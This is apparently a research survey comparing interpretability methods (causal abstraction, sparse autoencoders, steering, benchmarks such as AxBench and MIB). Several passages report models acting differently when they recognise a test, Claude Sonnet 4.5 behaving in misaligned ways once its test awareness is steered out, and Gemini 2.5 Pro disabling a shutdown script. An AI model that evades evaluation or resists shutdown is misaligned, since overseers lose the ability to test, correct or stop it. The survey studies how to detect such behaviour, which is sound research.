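Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. One convincing piece of evidence may be enough to show that a model is deceptive, but to clear a model, auditors would have to show that they have missed nothing, and current methods explain only a small part of what a large model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for crucial failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.

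Causal abstraction results apply to particular tasks and inputs, and a mechanism for deception might be inactive on all of them, especially if the model can recognise a test. This is a serious problem for the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

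Nanda thinks interpretability is still worth having as one safeguard among several, because behavioural tests are unreliable too. Causal abstraction might also detect some deception that nobody has described in advance. Suppose a model computes the true answer in its usual way but then gives a false one. In counterfactual simulation, the copied activations should produce the true answer in other contexts, and the mismatch with what the model said would lower the score. Huang and colleagues did not test this on deceptive models, and the method would give no warning about a model that behaves well throughout testing. The possibility of detecting some deception is a good reason to use the method as an extra check, but it doesn't answer Nanda's point about reliability.

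### When the parts change but the computation does not

Philosophers call a computation multiply realizable if different physical parts can carry it out. This limits safety claims based on mechanisms, because an experiment verifies a mechanism only in particular parts of a particular network. Further training might move the computation to other parts, or the network might already have a second way to produce the same result. A monitor on the original parts could then miss an unsafe computation that was still running.

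Khanzadeh and colleagues found a version of this problem in their digit classifiers. Sometimes a network bypassed a unit that every candidate explanation relied on. Guarantees about interventions on that unit could then be false without any sign of it, although twenty more interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69% of those guarantees.

The best reply is that causal abstraction already separates the algorithm from the parts of the network that carry it out. If training moves a variable to a different part of the network, researchers can learn a new alignment map and repeat the swaps, and the same readable algorithm may still pass the test. The same algorithm may also describe several networks. Prakash and colleagues studied belief tracking in three models, ranging from 14 billion to 405 billion parameters.

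This reply saves the explanation, but the evidence for it covers only the version of the model that researchers tested, so developers would have to repeat the experiments after each round of training. Geiger and colleagues accept that predicting a system's behaviour after further training requires understanding how it learns, which a verified algorithm alone does not provide. Retesting may also miss a second route that the network rarely uses, unless researchers disturb the parts that their explanation leaves out.

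## How does the approach compare with other ways of interpreting models?

Causal abstraction takes a lot of work. Other methods read or change a model's activations with much less effort, so the best choice depends on what a researcher wants to achieve.

### Prediction, control and understanding

In the 2024 talk, Geiger recommended probes for prediction and distributed alignment search for understanding. A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it.

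Geiger thought researchers who want to control a model should first try prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). Anyone who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, can ask it to. A basic form of steering takes the model's average activations on angry texts, subtracts the average on calm texts, and adds the difference to the model's activations to make it angrier. Geiger complained that researchers often don't compare steering with the simpler options, and he knew of no setting where steering was clearly better.

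*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Geiger co-wrote, compared methods for controlling two Gemma 2 models. Each method was used to make the models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts came from a published list of sparse autoencoder features. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A second test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, using the same AUC-ROC score as the tests on altered inputs, where guessing scores 0.5.

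| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (low-cost fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained for both tests) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
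| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

In AxBench, prompting was the best way to steer models. Probes were excellent at detection but almost useless for steering, which supports Geiger's advice to use different tools for prediction and control. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, since counting words alone scored 0.914. AxBench didn't test Geiger's own method, distributed alignment search, so it supports his doubts about other methods without showing that his is better.

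The sparse autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from their own feature list. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the list's automatically written labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts. Sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA's score, though not to prompting's, which shows that their directions were useful but that finding them took labelled data.

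Steering now seems to be the right tool in at least one setting. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues discuss Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time. It is hard to write tests realistic enough to fool a capable model, so steering offered something that better data might not.

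### Locating a variable chosen in advance

To locate a variable, researchers must be able to change it without changing anything else. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark that Geiger co-wrote, tests this with facts about entities such as cities. If researchers change the continent that a model associates with Paris, the model should change its answer about which continent Paris is in, but not about which language is spoken in Paris.

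*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which has Geiger as joint first author, combines part of RAVEL with other tasks in a broader benchmark. In one task, the model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then outputs the letter at that position. Researchers swap the supposed representation of the position between two prompts that use different letters. If they have isolated the position, the model should output the letter at the new position in the original prompt. If it outputs a letter from the other prompt, they have copied the answer letter instead.

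The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The researchers used the proposed algorithm to learn which neurons and sparse autoencoder features to swap.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
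| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| All activations at that place | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

Distributed alignment search had the best average in almost every test, and sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons. However, distributed alignment search trains its directions to maximise the accuracy that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues found its success unsurprising and treat it as a target for methods that learn features without supervision. Geiger helped create both the method and the benchmark. Outsiders can challenge the result by submitting other methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data.

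The results for addition are discouraging. The hypothesis was that models carry the one, as children learn to do at school. In 17 + 25 the units add up to more than ten, so a 1 is carried, but in 30 + 47 there is no carry. If the hypothesis is right, copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama answered 96% of the additions correctly, but even at the best layer the swaps produced the predicted answer only 65% of the time, and Gemma's results were no better than chance. The models may add in some other way. The algorithm is still a clear illustration of the method, and Geiger used it for teaching in the 2026 Stanford course.

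Models may also store the carried 1 non-linearly. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in a later competition based on MIB. But better scores from more flexible maps are hard to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can learn part of the task themselves.

The group has also tried to automate the search for variables. In HyperDAS (2025), a second network takes a plain-language description of a concept and chooses where in the model to intervene. Geiger called this ambitious and said it had worked "in a very toy setting". The method could save researchers from searching layer by layer, but someone still has to name the concept.

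### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they don't need anyone to name a concept first. Geiger raised several objections to them in 2024. The most basic was that developers train them only on the activations a network produces when it runs normally, never on what happens when someone changes those activations. Geiger compared this to "doing science without ever doing experiments".

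A questioner at the talk replied that nothing in a neural network is hidden, so observing it should be as informative as intervening. Geiger disagreed, and the digit classifiers described earlier support his view, because unedited pictures could not show whether the classifiers relied on shape or color. Researchers can still intervene on a sparse autoencoder's features after training it, so the objection to sparse autoencoders is more about how researchers find features than whether they can test them.

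Geiger also objected that a sparse autoencoder breaks up activations the same way in every context, although a network might use the same direction for different purposes in different tasks. Distributed alignment search avoids this assumption by learning a separate map for each variable and task, but its results then apply only to that task.

Researchers who worked on sparse autoencoders have since lent support to his complaint that nobody had defined success in advance. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from few features. The team now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on these features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, and this turned out to be largely false.

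Geiger's last objection was that anyone who can say what a feature should do can also collect labelled examples and train a better feature. He concluded that sparse autoencoders would "basically never" supply the features used in critical applications. Results from AxBench and MIB mostly support him, but both benchmarks only test concepts that someone has already named.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders value them for finding things nobody thought to look for. In one project that Nanda's team supervised, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that were active when a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model decline to answer a simple question, or invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know". The researchers found their hypothesis without labels and then tested it with an intervention.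 The hidden-goal audit and Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words are also examples of discovery without labels.

Geiger granted in 2024 that sparse autoencoders might find a feature nobody had thought of. By 2026 he and his co-authors at Goodfire were calling them "valuable tools" for breaking a model into features at scale. Nanda's team similarly considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovery, but thinks a purpose-built dataset is better once researchers know what they want to study. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much effort researchers should put into sparse autoencoders.

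### Curved representations

Goodfire's researchers have since criticised sparse autoencoders on different grounds. They argue that networks often represent a concept along a curve, which a single direction cannot capture.

Their simplest example uses mountain car, a simulation of a car in a valley between two hills. They trained a small model to predict the next image from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled. Sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there.

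In a language model, the researchers found a curve of words that rhyme, or nearly rhyme, with "-ore". The sparse autoencoder represented it with 23 features, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "The word 'correlation'", neither of which mentions rhyme. The researchers wrote that sparse autoencoders tend to "shatter" curved structures into apparently unrelated pieces.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a follow-up that Geiger also co-wrote, refined this claim. On artificial data, a sparse autoencoder could give every point on a curve its own feature, or describe the whole curve with a few shared ones. On real networks the result was in between, and features covered overlapping regions. On a curve for temperature, for example, one feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. The researchers recovered whole curves in Llama-3.1-8B by grouping features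 that tend to be active together. Sparse autoencoders had therefore kept much of the structure, but it was not visible in any single feature.

This work revises the earlier reliance on linear directions, though Geiger had already urged researchers in 2024 to stay open to non-linear features. The revision matters more for steering than for interchange interventions. For example, a model may represent the months as a circle that lies in a flat plane. Copying both coordinates from another run moves the activations to another point on the circle, whereas pushing them in one direction takes them off it. Distributed alignment search can therefore handle some curved structures if it swaps enough dimensions.

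The mountain-car experiment is a clear demonstration, but it used a small model and a variable the researchers already knew. Goodfire also sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the research is useful.

Not everyone at the company thinks interpretation should start with curves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its interpretable units. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models. This fits MIB's finding that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoder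 features, although the directions learned by distributed alignment search usually did better than either.

### Is a full explanation worth pursuing?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are too complex for this kind of explanation. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. Compression also discards unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

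Geiger would agree about the molecules, since causal abstraction is meant to replace many small parts with a few larger quantities. But he expects those quantities to form an algorithm that people can follow, which Hendrycks and Hiscott regard as an unproven assumption. The study of Llama's addition also shows that an explanation of one task doesn't have to compress the whole model. Still, the point about unusual cases is strong, because a high average accuracy can hide the failures that matter for safety.

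Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the mechanism. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. One of its early techniques, linear artificial tomography, scored only 0.127 for steering in AxBench. AxBench is a limited test of the approach, since many of its concepts are about particular words rather than broad traits such as honesty.

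Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, though it accepts that others may reasonably pursue it. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable version of it in today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers could investigate this without looking inside the model. They read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

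The team disagrees with Geiger that safety work needs a verified mechanism, and argues that partial understanding is often enough. It no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that don't. It also raises a technical problem for causal abstraction, since other parts of a network may compensate for an intervention and make the result hard to interpret.

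The two sides are closer on standards of evidence. When someone asked Geiger in 2024 whether researchers should use the theory of causal abstraction instead of checking hypotheses informally, he replied that the full formalism is "basically never necessary". He cared more that researchers decide in advance what would count as failure, which is why he admired Redwood Research's strict tests. Nanda's team likewise wants every project to face an objective test.

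However, simple methods such as reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities over the past year. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and investigating why a model misbehaved. The team also studies models at different levels of abstraction.

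Lindsey disagrees with Geiger about what has to come first. Geiger and his co-authors at Goodfire think that building models people can audit with confidence requires a deeper understanding of representations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Anthropic's earlier programme concentrated on breaking models into components, not on testing proposed algorithms, so this change is not a direct judgement on causal abstraction. Causal abstraction could even help with the new work, in which investigators often want to know which factor led a model to misbehave. Once they have a candidate, they can swap its value between two runs to see whether the behaviour changes.
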